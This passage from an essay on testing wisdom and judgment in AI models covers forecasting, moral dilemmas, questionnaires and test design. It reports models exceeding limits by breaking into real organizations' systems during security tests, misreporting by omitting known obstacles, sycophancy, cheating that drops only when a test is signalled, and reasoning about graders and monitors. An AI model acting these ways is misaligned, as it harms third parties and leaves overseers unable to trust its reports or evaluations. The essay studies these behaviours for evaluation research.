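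*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) casts doubt on what the rising scores of other models mean. Across 25 rounds of ForecastBench, the information models added to the market price stayed near zero and didn't grow with scale. Superforecasters added far more in the one round with human data. Deferring to a well-informed crowd is often wise, but a forecast made that way mostly reflects the crowd's judgment rather than the model's.

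A tournament run by the forecasting site Metaculus avoids some of these problems. Ten professional forecasters answer the same new questions as the AI systems each season, and Metaculus hides their forecasts from the AI systems so that they can't copy them. It then compares the professionals as a team with a team of the ten best AI systems. A negative score means that the professionals did better:

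| Season | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | -11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | -8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | -17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | -20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | -1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | -0.3 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer difference is far too small to distinguish from zero (*p* = .935). Human professionals still took the top four individual places. The AI systems may also have found relevant odds on other sites. But together with ForecastBench, the tournament is strong evidence that AI systems now forecast about as well as expert humans on questions of this kind.

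It is less clear how much of this progress comes from more capable models. In spring 2026, Metaculus gave 65 simple forecasting programs the same instructions but different models. GPT-5.1 came first with an average score of 11.3, ahead of the newer GPT-5.2 at 8.6 and the older o3 at 8.5, though the confidence intervals overlapped. None of these programs reached the top ten in the main tournament, although at least one had in each earlier season. Outside developers had built better systems for research and for combining forecasts, so some of the recent progress comes from how people use the models.

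### Moral dilemmas

Moral problems have no outcome to check, so researchers look at the reasons models give. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six well-known dilemmas. In one, a man called Heinz can't afford a drug that might save his dying wife and has to decide whether to steal it. Other AI models sorted more than 600 answers into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. At the lowest stages people think about punishment and their own interests, at the middle stages about rules and what others expect, and at the highest about universal principles.

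About half of human adults reason mainly at stage 4, and only about 20 percent at stages 5 and 6, whereas 86 percent of the models' answers were at stages 5 and 6. Size made little difference. All 13 models averaged between 5 and 6, including the smallest, Ministral 8B, at 5.17. Larger models tended to rank higher (a correlation of .52), but the gains shrank above about 70 billion parameters.

Some models also cited lofty principles to justify actions that fit a lower stage of moral development. Kasat and colleagues conclude that models show "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught them to sound like mature moral reasoners without the development that normally lies behind such language.

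The high stages are weak evidence for that. A model that learns from adult writing, including a great deal of philosophy, need not go through the stages a child does, and textbooks discuss these dilemmas at length. The mismatch between reasons and choices would be more worrying, but it is hard to assign a choice to a stage. Kohlberg classified people by their reasons because someone at any stage might decide that Heinz should steal the drug.

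If the mismatch is real, it may shrink as models become more capable. It was largest in mid-sized models such as GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, and smallest in the largest models with special training in reasoning, such as DeepSeek R1. Those models differ from the others in both size and training, so the study can't show which of the two helped.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) defended the models' performance on MoReBench, a set of dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. Even leading models had missed many of those points in their written analyses. Zhu and Lazar argued that the comparison was unfair because the philosophers had written lists and the models had written essays. They asked models to write lists too, and used an AI judge to count how many of the philosophers' points the lists included.

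| Models | Philosophers' points covered in a list | Covered in a written analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84–89% | 68–72% |
| Four small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) | 81–86% | 54–58% |

The small models listed moral considerations nearly as well as the large ones, and LLaMA 3.1 8B did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the large models' analyses covered more of what the philosophers raised, by about 15 percentage points. Capability thus seems to matter more for bringing morally relevant considerations into an answer than for knowing them.

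Zhu and Lazar also found faults in the philosophers' lists. By the benchmark's own rules, 44 percent of them were not general enough, and correcting this raised the models' scores by an average of 18 points, so MoReBench's original scores were too low. But a model can also look thorough by listing many points, because each one is another chance to match one of the philosophers' points, and the models included many that the philosophers hadn't. Good judgment requires knowing which points matter most. A model could list every consideration about the brother who takes his mother's money, including his hurt feelings and her right to decide for herself, and still fail to conclude that the payments must stop until someone has asked her.

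### Conduct in real tasks

Models increasingly act as well as advise, and when they act, their judgment has direct consequences. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations during security tests. In September the company reported a fourth case. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

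*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Their instructions gave them good reason to believe that nobody could get hurt, but good judgment also requires considering what happens if a belief is wrong. The models would have lost very little by stopping to check if the system was simulated, whereas carrying on could harm people who had nothing to do with the test if it was real. Even a modest chance that it was real was therefore a good reason to stop.

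The four cases show that a model can be very skilled at a task and still judge badly whether to continue with it, but we can't tell from them whether capability made the models' judgment better or worse. A weaker model might have been just as reckless but unable to get into any real system, so there would have been no incident to report. The cases also don't show how often models make this mistake. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts without finding a fifth case, but in most of those Claude probably had no opportunity to make the mistake. The company had identified only 141,000 in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet during a security test. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate independently.

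## What happens when human tests of wisdom are given to AI models?

Researchers have given AI models many of the tests that psychologists use on people, including questionnaires, letters from advice columns and a test for pilot applicants. Models often score as well as people or better. The scores are harder to interpret, because a test that measures judgment in people may measure something else in a model.

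### Questionnaires

To rate "I always try to look at all sides of a problem", a person thinks back over many ordinary days. A model normally can't do this, because it starts each conversation with no memory of the others. Its rating could still be accurate if training had given it a correct picture of how it usually answers. But the model could also be repeating its developer's description of it, or imitating how people tend to fill in questionnaires. Researchers can tell whether the rating is accurate only by comparing it with what the model does. Some statements, such as "I have overcome many painful events in my life" in the SAWS, don't apply to a model at all because it hasn't had that kind of life.

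Models may also lean toward one end of the rating scale whatever a statement says. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used reversed statements to measure this response bias. An anxious person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool", while someone who agrees with everything will agree with both. Meyer and colleagues described each answer as

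answer = *m* + *k*(*t* − *m*) + *b* + noise

Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale, *t* is the trait, *b* is the bias, and *k* is 1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a reversed one. If a respondent on a 5-point scale averages 4 on ordinary statements and 2 on reversed ones, the trait is 4 and the bias is 0. If the respondent averages 4 on both, the trait is 3, which is neutral, and the bias is 1.

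The researchers gave a 300-statement personality questionnaire to 56 models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude, and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. People who agreed more with ordinary statements agreed less with reversed ones, with correlations of -.69 to -.82 for the five traits. Among the models, the correlations were positive, from .61 to .81. If ρ is this correlation, the share of the variation between respondents that comes from bias is (1 + ρ)/2, which is 9 to 16 percent for people and 81 to 90 percent for models. Five models answered all 300 statements with the same number.

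More capable models did better, but they still didn't do well. When the analysis included tests of risk-taking, the ten proprietary models had about half as much bias as the 46 open ones, but still more than twice as much as the average person. Even GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus had noticeably different profiles depending on whether the researchers used ordinary or reversed statements.

Bias accounts for 81 to 90 percent of the differences between models, which doesn't mean that it accounts for that much of any one model's answer. Developers train most assistants to behave in similar ways, so the models may differ little in personality, and even a modest bias would then explain most of the differences in their answers. But a researcher who ranked models with such a questionnaire would still mostly be ranking their biases.

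Psychologists usually check a questionnaire by looking at whether people answer related statements consistently. This wouldn't reveal that a model agrees with everything, because its answers would be perfectly consistent as long as all the statements were worded in the same direction. Across 29 questionnaires and tasks, Meyer and colleagues found that the models' apparent consistency depended almost entirely on the proportion of reversed items (*r* = -.95). It was excellent where there were few or none and close to zero where they made up half.

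Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, reached a more favorable view of human questionnaires. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 a survey of 13 statements about product recommendations on Amazon, covering how useful and easy to use the recommendations are and whether the respondent will buy from Amazon again. Each model took the survey 500 times. Models tend to give the same answers every time, so the researchers started each run with a random answer to a random question. The model then chose each remaining answer in light of the earlier ones.

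The models passed most of the standard checks. Answers about the same topic were correlated, except for LLaMA-2's answers about buying. Ratings of usefulness and ease of use predicted the intention to buy, explaining 44 percent of its variation for GPT-4o and 60 percent among 248 people.

However, all 13 statements are favorable to Amazon or its recommendations. A model that started with a randomly high or low rating and kept its later ratings close to it would produce much of this pattern. That wouldn't explain why answers agreed more within a topic than between topics, but a model could produce this by rating similarly worded statements alike. Another important difference is that ease of use predicted buying more strongly than usefulness did among people (coefficients of .65 and .22), while usefulness was the stronger predictor in all four models.

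Neither study included a wisdom scale, but the same problem would arise with one. A model that answered 4 out of 5 to everything would average 4 on a wisdom scale with no reversed statements and 3 on a scale with half of them reversed. The 3D-WS has many reversed statements, whereas the SAWS mostly rewards agreement, so this model might look wise on the SAWS and ordinary on the 3D-WS. The SWIS has a different flaw, because it asks about a real conflict with a close friend, which a model would have to make up.

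Some older results look like this kind of bias. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, gave models such as GPT-4o, DeepSeek v2.5 and Llama 2 many human questionnaires, reasoning problems and economic games. All the models rated themselves higher than people do on rational decision-making, but most also described themselves as avoidant, dependent and spontaneous. On another questionnaire, the models preferred rational to intuitive thinking, yet all except GPT-4 also rated themselves higher than people do on intuitive thinking. A tendency to agree would explain why the models accepted such different descriptions of themselves, though Zhou and colleagues didn't test for it.

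### Letters to an advice columnist

Performance measures avoid some of these difficulties because the model discusses someone else's dilemma instead of describing itself. The most direct such test was informal. In *Dear AI*, a 2024 article for a BBC series, David Robson describes asking Grossmann whether a chatbot's wise reasoning could be measured. Grossmann wrote prompts based on letters to the "Dear Abby" column and gave them to GPT-4 and Claude Opus, and his research assistants scored the answers.

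In one letter, a newly married woman complains that her husband insists they go to bed at the same time. GPT-4 replied that the outcome would depend on how well the couple communicated and respected each other's needs. It suggested agreeing on a bedtime, accepting separate bedtimes or seeing a counselor, and it called the husband's behavior controlling and unhealthy. The reply scored two out of three each for recognizing possible change, seeking compromise and predicting a resolution, but zero for both intellectual humility and considering different perspectives.

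The zeros seem fair. GPT-4 was given only the wife's side, but its response criticized the husband as though his motives were clear, and didn't explore why going to bed together mattered so much to him. It did well on three dimensions, but two of them, compromise and resolution, are the most doubtful part of Grossmann's scoring.

Grossmann's overall impression was that the chatbots could seem better than people on a range of dimensions, except for intellectual humility. But according to Robson, the pattern in the bedtime answer was fairly typical of both chatbots, so they may have been weak at perspective-taking too. Grossmann called the analysis "quick and dirty". No group of people answered exactly the same prompts, so the comparison with humans is rough.

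GPT-4 and the Claude Opus of 2024 are now very old models, and no formal study seems to have tested newer ones on Grossmann's letters or the Berlin problems yet. The AA-Omniscience results show that some current models are much better than earlier ones at declining factual questions they can't answer. But a model that admits it doesn't know a date might still fail to notice that it has heard only one side of a quarrel.

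### Tests with an answer key

A situational judgment test describes an awkward social situation, often at work, and asks which of several responses is best and which is worst. Employers use such tests because the scores predict how well people do their jobs. In *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (2024), Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues gave a 12-situation test to five chatbots, ten times each, and to 276 pilot applicants. During the test's development, 109 experts had rated the possible responses. Scores run from -24 to 24, and random answers would average 0.

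| Test taker | Average score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.4 |
| Copilot | 17.5 |
| you.com's assistant | 16.8 |
| ChatGPT | 14.5 |
| Pilot applicants | 14.2 |
| Gemini | 13.9 |

If the applicants' scores follow a bell curve, Claude did better than about 94 percent of them. This is impressive because the applicants were well educated and had a strong reason to try hard. The models also can't have memorized the answers, since the answer key wasn't public.

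The chatbots' mistakes were less like people's. In one situation, none of the five chatbots chose the best response in any of the 50 runs, although 59 percent of the applicants did. In another, Claude missed both the best and the worst response all ten times. A popular chatbot could give the same bad advice to everyone who asks, whereas someone who asks five friends may hear a bad idea from only one of them.

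Mittelstädt and colleagues also point out that a high score means agreement with Western experts, and that nobody knows whether the test predicts a chatbot's behavior in other settings the way it predicts a person's. The same doubt applies to tests of emotional intelligence, where models have a larger lead. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports that six models, including ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3, answered 81 percent of the questions correctly on five standard tests, while people averaged 56 percent.

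Newer models do less well when the material comes from real conversations. *PerSo* (2026) uses discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. The strongest model slightly outdid the best human participant on the part of the test that measures social behavior, but the best human beat every model at inferring what the people in the conversation believed, intended and felt. Beating the best participant is much harder than beating the average of a few hundred, so these results don't contradict the earlier ones. They suggest that a model can be better at persuading people than at understanding them.

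*Rationality Check!* also tested models on problems and games with answer keys. Models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek v2.5 were less prone than people to most of the decision-making errors that psychologists study. They were worse than people at inductive, deductive and causal reasoning, though this is surely no longer true of the leading models. Zhou and colleagues warn that the models may have seen similar questions in training, which is very likely for questions about errors that are standard in psychology textbooks.

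How models compared with people in the games depended heavily on the scoring standard. Zhou and colleagues scored several games by how closely players followed the strategy that game theory prescribes for self-interested players, which in a public goods game means keeping one's own money. Most of the models scored lower than people in this part of the benchmark. When the researchers instead scored games by how well the players did together, nearly all the models scored higher than people. Psychologists who consider concern for others part of wisdom would be unlikely to mark a player down for contributing to the common pot.

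### What 90 out of 100 means

VirtueMap is the test that comes closest to scoring wisdom. In *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas*, Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos (2026) gave it to nine families of models, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen. The test has seven everyday dilemmas. In one, a colleague asks you to say nothing about their mistake in a spreadsheet, after management has already praised the report based on it. The model ranks five responses, which range from reporting the mistake at once to leaving the report unchanged. The researchers compare the model's ranking with five others, which order the same responses by how well they express practical wisdom, justice, truthfulness, courage and temperance respectively.

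The models averaged 90.4 out of 100 on practical wisdom, their highest score on any of the virtues. To score a model, the researchers give 5 points to the first response in both the model's ranking and the reference ranking, 4 to the second, and so on down to 1. They multiply each response's points in the two rankings and add up the five products. The sum ranges from 35 for opposite rankings to 55 for identical ones, and the researchers rescale it to run from 0 to 100.

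A high score therefore takes less than one might think:

| What the test taker can tell | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random order) | 50 |
| Which response is worst | 75 |
| Which responses are best and worst | 90 |
| The full order | 100 |

The models' average score is what someone would get by recognizing the best and worst responses and guessing the order of the other three. The worst response is usually not hard to spot. For example, in a dilemma about a project that may be going wrong, one option is to stay silent until the problem is undeniable.

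The scores are also too high for the test to show which model is wisest. Averages ranged only from 87.4 for Llama to 93.4 for Qwen, with margins of error of up to about 5 points either way. The reference rankings may also be less reliable than they look. The researchers kept a ranking only if at least 95 percent of more than 100 respondents confirmed it, but the respondents saw the proposed ranking first, and accepting a sensible ranking is easier than writing a different one.

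Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos say the scores describe how models rank responses and aren't evidence that models have virtues. They think the high scores for practical wisdom reflect a general preference for balanced options in models trained to follow instructions.

### Advice that people like

Researchers can also test advice without an answer key by asking people which advice they prefer. In a 2023 study, each participant read a letter to an advice column, the columnist's reply and a reply by ChatGPT, without knowing which was which. One letter came from a marine biologist in California whose boyfriend had to move to the Rocky Mountains for work. The University of Melbourne's *Move over, agony aunt* reports that about three-quarters of the participants found ChatGPT's advice more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful, and better overall. Yet The Decoder reports that 77 percent would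 rather have a human answer their own questions, although participants couldn't reliably tell the two apart.

Scientific American describes a preprint by Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and colleagues in which 900 people rated GPT-4o's advice as "more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct" than that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes an ethics column for the *New York Times*. Because GPT-4o was trained on so much text from the internet, its training data probably included many of his columns, and it may have learned from them.

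Newer models also do well when the task is to find a way out of a dilemma. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) compares alternatives proposed by people with those from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5. The models scored 82 to 91 for moral novelty, compared with 66.5 for people. Their lead was much smaller on whether the people involved would cooperate (78 to 81, compared with 75.5). Cooperation probably matters more in practice, since an original solution doesn't help if the people involved won't go along with it.

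These studies show that people like the models' advice, but not that the advice is good. People also liked the sycophantic answers in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. Readers of a stranger's letter have less reason to want flattery, but they may still prefer answers that are long, warm and polished. *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* questions similar findings about empathy by comparing them to the wisdom of crowds. The average of many people's guesses is usually better than a single guess, and a model that has learned from millions of writers may have a similar advantage over one columnist. If so, its advice could be better than most individuals' even if it doesn't understand the letter especially well.

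### Showing wise reasoning and using it

Grossmann told Robson that showing something that resembles wise reasoning is very different from using it. People can also sound wise without reasoning wisely, which was Ardelt's complaint about the Berlin interviews. But raters who hear a person consider both sides of a quarrel can usually assume that the person worked this out on the spot. A model may have been trained on thousands of letters about husbands and bedtimes, along with the columnists' replies, and could write a similar reply without working out anything about this couple.

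One way to tell the difference is to use dilemmas that the model can't have read. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, did this with six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. They first used 12 dilemmas from published research and asked 590 people to compare pairs of answers without telling them who wrote which. The models did at least as well as ordinary people on every question. For example, the results imply that GPT-4o's answer would beat the human one about 58 percent of the time at picking out the morally relevant features of a dilemma, and Claude's about 53 percent.

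A follow-up test used 12 new dilemmas that left out morally loaded words and buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. Claude's answer would now beat a person's only about 41 percent of the time, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek also fell significantly behind people. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and o1 did about as well as people. Once the models had settled on which features mattered, all six could still give reasons and reach a conclusion as well as people.

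This fits the warning from Johnson and colleagues that a model may imitate wise decisions in familiar situations and fail in unfamiliar ones. But the new dilemmas were both unfamiliar and cluttered, so either change could have caused the drop. The raters' judgment may also be unreliable. Kilov and colleagues included answers from professional moral philosophers in the second experiment, and the raters liked them no better than ordinary people's. Perhaps philosophers aren't better at everyday dilemmas, or perhaps the raters couldn't recognize a better analysis. If they couldn't, the models' scores would mean less too.

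All six models have since been replaced, and Seth Lazar, one of the researchers, is now more optimistic about newer ones. But the dilemmas in his study with Menghang Zhu were already neatly summarized, so the results don't show whether newer models can find what matters in a story full of irrelevant details. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30 percent, even in fairly clear cases.

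A model's moral advice can depend on how a question is worded, as well as on the dilemma itself. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports on an experiment in which models tended to favor doing nothing and to answer "no" rather than "yes", even when the situation was logically the same. Someone who asks "Should I report my colleague?" might get different advice from someone who asks "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?" This resembles response bias in questionnaires.

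A model's advice may also depend on who is asking. In a wisdom test, the model comments on a stranger's letter to a columnist. Most people who consult a chatbot are asking about themselves, so the model can flatter the person it is advising, and GPT-4o was among the sycophantic models in Cheng and colleagues' study. The raters who preferred its advice to Appiah's were judging how it handles an ethical question from a column, which is weak evidence of how it would answer a husband who asks whether he is right about bedtime.

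## What would a sound test of wisdom in AI require?

Johnson, Grossmann and their co-authors suggest starting from the tasks that measure wise reasoning in people. They would give AI models new, more detailed versions of these tasks and have human raters use fixed criteria to score both the answer and how the model reached it. Another AI model could take over the scoring if its scores matched the human raters' scores. The test would also include problems that AI agents may face themselves, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request.

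This is an outline of a test, and a model could do well on a careless version of it without having good judgment.

### New dilemmas with enough detail

A model has probably read the dilemma about the 15-year-old girl who wants to get married, along with accounts of what raters look for in an answer. Johnson and colleagues therefore want researchers to keep a task's structure but change its surface details. The rewritten dilemma may also be harder, which researchers can check by giving both versions to people who know neither. If people average 3 out of 7 on both, and a model drops from 5.5 on the original to 4.5 on the rewrite, the model probably scored higher on the original because it was familiar with it.

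Test problems need detail because a model can answer a one-sentence problem with advice that would suit almost any family. If it instead gets a folder of emails, bank statements and conflicting accounts, it has to work out what is important.

Details also let researchers check whether a model's advice depends on the facts. In one of Johnson and colleagues' examples, Willa's children are fighting about money. She advises them to compromise for the sake of their relationship, but she would question that advice if one child was taking advantage of the other. A test could include two versions of this case that differ only in a few lines revealing the exploitation. A model that recommends the same compromise both times has failed to account for the decisive fact. Such pairs would also correct a weakness in Grossmann's scoring, which gives credit for compromise even where it is a mistake.

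### Scoring the reasoning

Johnson and colleagues cite evidence that models can make up explanations that don't match how they reached their answers. Pairs like Willa's help with this problem too, because they show what a decision depends on regardless of how the model explains it.

Scoring by key phrases would be especially easy to fool, because a model could learn to put the phrases in every answer. Kaman, Sharma and Banerjee (2025), in *Modeling Wise Decision Making*, showed 100 people in India drawings of 13 moral dilemmas, such as finding a wallet, and recorded them thinking aloud. Phrases like "I might be wrong" and "it depends" counted toward intellectual humility. The resulting wisdom scores correlated at about .20 to .22 with established scales, so such phrases may be weak evidence of wisdom when people don't know that they earn points.

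Human raters who read for meaning are harder to fool, but they shouldn't know whether a person or a model wrote an answer. Removing the names isn't enough. In *A moral Turing test*, the word "appropriate" was a strong sign that one of OpenAI's older models had written a moral argument, and participants noticed. An editor could rewrite all the answers in the same plain style and cut them to a similar length. Raters could then guess whether a person or a model wrote each one. If their scores still depended on their guesses, the editing hadn't worked.

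The scoring criteria need testing too. Zhu and Lazar scored the same answers against criteria written by philosophers and criteria written by AI models, where both versions expressed the same moral point. The answers met the philosophers' version less often, so a model's score can depend on how a criterion is worded.

Human scoring is too slow for thousands of answers. *Shadows of wisdom* (Stavropoulos, Crone and Grossmann, 2024) tested whether language models could score accounts of workplace conflicts by 347 Canadian and American adults. The models checked the accounts for intellectual humility, perspective-taking, open-mindedness and a search for compromise. They agreed with expert human coders more than 80 percent of the time.

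Some of that agreement would happen by chance, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*observed agreement* − *chance agreement*) / (1 − *chance agreement*)

The best programs had a median kappa of .80. If two coders each find compromise in half of the accounts, they will agree 50 percent of the time by chance, so a kappa of .80 means they agree 90 percent of the time.

That is good enough for many purposes, but it may not hold for answers written by AI. Suppose 95 percent of models' answers mention compromise. Two coders would then agree about 90.5 percent of the time by chance, and even 93 percent agreement would give a kappa of only .26. The programs were also somewhat worse at recognizing intellectual humility, the criterion on which chatbots did badly in Grossmann's informal test. Researchers would therefore have to check automated scores against human ones again on models'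 answers, separately for each criterion.

An AI judge might also favor its own work. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of an Anthropic report on Claude Mythos Preview, that model rated a text less than 0.2 points higher on a 10-point scale when told that Claude had written it. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a measurable bias. A judge from a different developer would be a sensible precaution.

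### Scoring calibration

Most existing tests of machine metacognition measure calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Johnson and colleagues point out that calibration is easier to score than perspective-taking, but that existing tests cover only narrow, well-defined tasks. A wisdom test could measure calibration by asking for predictions that researchers can check.

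As an illustration, suppose three models read the files of 100 family disputes that ended in a mediated agreement, and 70 of the agreements lasted a year. For each dispute, a model gives the probability that the agreement lasted. A model that always says 70 percent is off by .3 in 70 cases and by .7 in 30, so its Brier score, in the version that runs from 0 to 1, is

(70 × .3² + 30 × .7²) / 100 = .21

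Lower scores are better:

| Model's forecasts | Brier score | Part due to poor calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 70% for every agreement | .210 | 0 |
| 95% for every agreement | .2725 | .0625 |
| 90% for half of them (45 of 50 lasted), 50% for the rest (25 of 50 lasted) | .170 | 0 |

The overconfident model's answers reflect exactly as much knowledge as those of the model that always answers 70 percent, but its score is worse by .0625, the square of the gap between its confidence (.95) and how often it was right (.70). The last model is no better calibrated than the first, but it distinguishes strong agreements from weak ones. A wisdom test should therefore report calibration and knowledge separately.

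The Brier score also discourages both bluffing and needless hedging. Lower scores are better, and a model that estimates a 90 percent chance that an agreement will last has an expected score of .09 if it reports that estimate and .25 if it reports 50 percent. Raters who give credit for "I might be wrong" don't discourage either bluffing or needless hedging.

### Ordinary conduct and the model's own mistakes

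A model may give wise advice when asked and show little judgment the rest of the time. The distinction between best effort and typical conduct therefore matters for models too, and a wisdom test should measure both. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also draws this distinction.

For example, one version of a dilemma could ask for advice about a brother who has been taking money from his mother. Another could ask only for help shortening an angry email that calls the brother a thief, with the mother's written permission for the payments among the attachments. A model that mentions the permission in 95 of 100 runs when giving advice, but in only 40 when editing the email, can judge the case but often fails to when it isn't asked to. Developers could also look at real work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a section on forecasting misaligned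 behavior by simulating deployment on the company's internal coding traffic.

People reason less wisely about their own troubles than about a friend's, and a test could look for a similar gap in models. In one version, the model's earlier actions in the conversation include accidentally deleting some customer records. In the other, the user pastes in a log of the same actions and says a different agent took them. In both versions, the model then writes a report for the owner of the records, and raters compare how openly it describes the loss and how carefully it looks for the cause.

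A model may not have a person's pride to protect, but it might still do worse on its own mistake if training that rewards finished work taught it to hide failures. This is plausible because OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A third version, in which the user deleted the records, would test for sycophancy.

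Researchers should report the scores for each version as well as the gap between them, because a model that is equally evasive about everybody's mistakes would have no gap.

### Does the test add anything to capability?

A new test has discriminant validity if it measures something that existing tests don't. In Kaman and colleagues' study, wisdom scores were almost unrelated to scores on Raven's matrices, a test of fluid intelligence. But a test that has discriminant validity among people can lack it among AI models, because models that are good at one task tend to be good at most others.

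The test also needs criterion validity, meaning that its scores should predict how models behave. To check this, researchers could have reviewers rate the models' conduct in long, realistic tasks. These reviewers shouldn't be the same people or AI judges who scored the wisdom test, because their preference for certain answers would make the two sets of scores agree even if the test didn't predict behavior.

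Suppose wisdom scores correlate with good conduct at .60 across a group of models. That sounds excellent, but suppose wisdom and conduct each also correlate with capability at .70. The partial correlation estimates how closely wisdom (*W*) and good conduct (*G*) would be related among models of equal capability (*C*):

*r*(*WG*, given *C*) = (*r*(*WG*) − *r*(*WC*) × *r*(*GC*)) / √((1 − *r*(*WC*)²)(1 − *r*(*GC*)²))

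With these numbers, it is

(.60 − .70 × .70) / √(.51 × .51) = .11 / .51 ≈ .22

Capability alone would account for 49 percent of the variation in conduct, and adding the wisdom test would raise this to about 51 percent. A developer who already had the capability scores would learn very little about conduct from the wisdom test. If wisdom and conduct each correlated with capability at .10 instead, the partial correlation between wisdom and conduct, controlling for capability, would still be about .60.

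Even the .22 could be spurious. A capability score contains some random error, so controlling for the score removes only part of the effect of capability. If the score's reliability were about .82, the true correlations with capability would be high enough to explain the entire .60. The estimate would also be very imprecise. With 26 unrelated models, the number in Ren and colleagues' study, the confidence interval would run from about -.20 to .56.

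A sound wisdom test could still correlate highly with capability, because more capable models may judge better. A more direct way to check the test would be to train two versions of the same model that are equally capable, but one of which flatters users or hides its mistakes. A sound test should give that version a clearly lower score. Developers already know how to make such pairs, since researchers have deliberately made chatbots more or less sycophantic.

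### Models that recognize a test

Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, which AI researchers call evaluation awareness. OpenAI's November 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks), quoted by Mowshowitz, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. When Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, assessed the older model at high reasoning effort, it found evaluation awareness in 41.1 percent of samples, according to Forkast. Transformer reports that Apollo therefore concluded that low rates of misbehavior "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment."

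A model that recognizes a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. In 2025, Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reported that GPT-5 took fewer covert actions when it wrote that it was in an alignment test, but differences between the test scenarios explained the pattern. Anthropic estimated that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a pseudonymous critique, objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

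*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured the effect directly by giving Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. The sentence cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 percent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. The test was quick and used one very obvious trap. It may also understate the effect, because Fable 5.2 could have suspected a test even without the sentence.

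A wisdom test could use the same method and report how much scores rise when a model knows it is being tested. Training models not to mention their suspicions would be a poor solution. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied how the company's o3 model reasoned about graders and monitors. One scenario tempted the model to falsify records. Between an earlier stage of training and release, the share of samples containing such reasoning in that scenario fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent, and misbehavior fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. The researchers couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had only stopped writing down its thoughts about being watched.

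Johnson and colleagues accept that no test before release can determine how wise a model is. They want developers to introduce AI systems into the real world slowly, so that people can judge how the systems behave there.

### Training to the test

A good test may stop working once developers use it to improve their models. If they train a model by rewarding high scores on wisdom dilemmas, the model may learn what raters like without judging any better elsewhere. Developers can cause this without intending to. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that developers turn misbehavior they catch in real use into new tests and then improve their models' scores on them, which could favor models that are good at noticing oversight.

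Choosing between models can inflate scores too. Suppose a developer makes ten equally wise versions of a model, and random error in the test has a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the top scorer's result will be about 4.6 points above its true level. If the developer releases that version and publishes its score, the model will look wiser than it is.

An independent organization could keep some dilemmas secret, write new ones for each round and test only the version the developer intends to release. A model that scored 85 on published dilemmas and 70 on equally difficult new ones would probably have been trained to do well on the published ones. A September 2026 update to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card makes a related distinction by clarifying which alignment tests the company built after training. Because outsiders can't criticize dilemmas they haven't seen, the organization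 could publish each set after using it.

### Should there be a single score?

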